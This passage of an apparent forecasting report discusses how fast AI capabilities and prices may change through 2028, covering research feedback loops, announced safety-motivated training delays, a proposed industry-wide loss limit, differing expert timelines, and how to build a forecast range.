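The central estimate implies a much gentler acceleration than the word "explosion" suggests. In the model's long run, each doubling of cumulative research multiplies the rate of progress by $2^{r-1}$, where $r$ is the smaller return. A return of 1.07 raises the rate by 5% per doubling, which would be too small to detect over two or three years. A return of 2.52 nearly triples the rate, and a return of 0.45 cuts it by about a third. Tadepalli also leaves out the need for computation in training and experiments, which could stop the process even if both conditions hold.

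If AI research speeds itself up, prices would probably also fall faster, because better efficiency lets a provider produce the same quality with less computation.

### Deliberate delays

In late November 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, announced that the company had postponed pretraining its next model from November to January to better protect the model against theft and work on its alignment. The delay will last at least six weeks, and longer if progress on safety and security falls short, according to Daily Sabah's *Anthropic delays next AI model by at least 6 weeks*. Scripps News reports that the company also paused the general release of new advanced models.

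Six weeks makes little difference to a projection over two to three years, though it is a long time for companies that Amodei describes as rarely more than a few months apart. At 14 points a year, the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) rises by 1.6 points in six weeks, which is less than the uncertainty in the best model's score. A company that pauses alone can also delay the frontier, but only until a rival catches up. OpenAI halted the rollout of GPT-6.1 Astra in September over safety concerns and released GPT-6.2 Astra in November.

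Anthropic will also wait 14 days before it uses a newly trained model to help research later ones, which could have a more lasting effect. The Indian Express dates the training of three internal models to July, August to September, and September to October, about six weeks apart. If each model had to wait for help from the previous one, adding two weeks to each cycle would slow the progress that depends on this help by about a quarter. The actual effect is probably smaller, because researchers can keep using the previous model in the meantime.

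Pachocki's proposal goes further because it would bind several companies at once. Developers would agree not to let the loss fall below an agreed level until they reached a concrete safety milestone, such as a better way to monitor a model's reasoning. PYMNTS notes that he named no first limit or date, but a limit could take effect soon. OpenAI has a model with a loss of about 0.76, and at the pace METR measured for 2026, the loss would fall in about five months to 0.70, the top of the range in which Pachocki expects new abilities.

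Mowshowitz quotes a METR employee who prefers a limit on loss to one on computation, because much of the recent acceleration came from using computation more efficiently. Kaplan objected that a limit on loss would be easy to game and would push companies towards more RL. As o3 showed, ability can rise without lower loss, so the limit would slow progress that comes from lowering loss but not progress from RL. It would do even less to stop existing levels of quality from getting cheaper to serve.

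Political support for a slowdown is uncertain. OpenAI, Google DeepMind and SpaceXAI backed Amodei's earlier call for one, while President Trump and Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, opposed it. Amodei himself calls stopping or pausing AI development "both infeasible and undesirable". Delays of weeks or months therefore seem much more likely than a halt lasting years, though a serious accident could change that.

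### Current forecasts and their reasons

Forecasters who know all this still disagree. Dwarkesh Patel had been moderately bearish about the short term a year earlier, but said he had changed his mind in *The avalanche that hit math is coming for AI development* (November 2026). Two weeks later, the researcher Ege Erdil gave much later dates in a debate that Patel published as *AI researchers debate what we should do next*.

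| Forecaster | Forecast | Main reason |
|---|---|---|
| Todd | AI leads Anthropic's research by mid-2027 and may do nearly all of it by the end of that year | Extrapolation of Anthropic's internal data |
| Patel | AI matches the best AI researchers within a couple of years, and the best experts in every field by 2030 | The speed of progress in mathematics |
| *METR Time Horizons* | Even odds of artificial general intelligence within three years | Fast growth in time horizons, even if it slows |
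| Erdil | 20% chance before 2029 that an intelligence explosion produces AI better than any human expert; median of 2040 for full automation | Research needs growing supplies of computation (an argument Erdil made in 2025) |

Patel's reasoning depends on whether AI research resembles mathematics. In both, a simple idea can go unnoticed for years, which is why Pachocki expects a rush of advances in pretraining too. But a computer can check a proof with little compute, while testing an idea about pretraining may require a run that uses a lot of it. Erdil's argument gets stronger as the compute needed for such tests increases. METR did not find a bottleneck, which is evidence against Erdil's argument for the coming year but hardly any evidence against it for the 2030s.

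A forecaster's model can be unstable. Some of the people behind *AI 2027* built a simulation to estimate when AI would outperform the best programmers. After critics found errors in it, the corrected version moved the median from August 2027 to November 2029, according to AI Futures Notes' *Response to titotal’s critique of our AI 2027 timelines model*. That 27-month shift is longer than the whole period a two-year projection covers. The estimated chance of AI reaching this level by the end of 2027 fell from about 55% to about 30%.

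Carlini, writing in March 2025 shortly before joining Anthropic, concluded that forecasts should have wide error bars. He would not have been surprised if models surpassed human experts at most mental work within three to five years, or if progress plateaued. Even in his plateau scenario, costs keep falling considerably. The direction of prices is therefore more certain than the direction of quality.

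### How to state a range

To make a useful projection, a forecaster chooses one exact measure and takes a slow and a fast rate of change from different kinds of evidence. The forecaster then compounds both rates over the two to three years and considers whether an error in one year is likely to recur in the next.

The price of matching a score that the best models have just reached could reasonably fall 3-fold to 15-fold a year. The lower figure is close to how fast serving costs could fall after the one-time savings, and the upper figure is the highest that careful measurements support. Their geometric mean, $\sqrt{3 \times 15} \approx 6.7$, gives a fall of about 300-fold in three years.

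If the same rate holds for three years, the range runs from $3^3 = 27$-fold to $15^3 \approx 3{,}400$-fold. If the yearly rates were independent, fast and slow years would partly cancel, and the width of the range on a logarithmic scale would grow by a factor of $\sqrt{3}$ instead of 3, giving about 75-fold to 1,200-fold. The wider range is safer because the main uncertainties, such as how fast methods improve and whether equal scores mean equal quality, would affect every year in the same direction.

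A company that spends $100,000 a year on a fixed workload would then expect to pay about $330 a year after three years, with a range from $30 to $3,700. It should plan on $3,700, since overestimating the bill would do it little harm. These figures cover only the AI bill and assume the company keeps switching to the cheapest adequate model.

The table projects quality from the best public ECI score, 162.5 in June 2026, to December 2028, two and a half years later. The slow rate is Epoch AI's 6 points a year for models without reasoning, which would fit if RL stopped producing gains. The middle rate is the trend since September 2024, and the fast rate is 1.9 times that trend, based on the speedup measured at Anthropic. The fourth column assumes a test where the best model scored 20% in June 2026 and scores rise with ECI as steeply as on ARC-AGI. The last column uses the rule of thumb that a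 gain of five ECI points doubles the time horizon.

| Points a year | Gain | ECI in December 2028 | Score on the test | Time horizon multiplied by |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 6 | 15 | about 178 | 84% | 8 |
| 14 | 35 | about 198 | over 99% | about 130 |
| 27 | 68 | about 230 | nearly 100% | about 12,000 |

Uncertainty about the rate of improvement barely affects the forecast for the test, because even the slow trend would nearly saturate it. It matters much more for the time horizon, where the fast and slow trends give results that differ more than a thousandfold. Starting from 16 hours, the slow trend reaches tasks that take about three working weeks, and the middle trend reaches tasks that take about a working year. METR cannot yet measure either horizon reliably. Both are also horizons at 50% success, and the horizon for reliable work inside OpenAI hardly grew in 2026.

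The middle rate in the table should get only about half of the probability, because a trend this young has nearly an even chance of changing within two years. The rest goes to the slower and faster cases. Past forecasts of benchmark scores were more often too low than too high, so they give no reason to favour the slower case. A fair forecast for December 2028 is an ECI between about 178 and 230, most likely near 198, with a small chance that a stall leaves it below that range.
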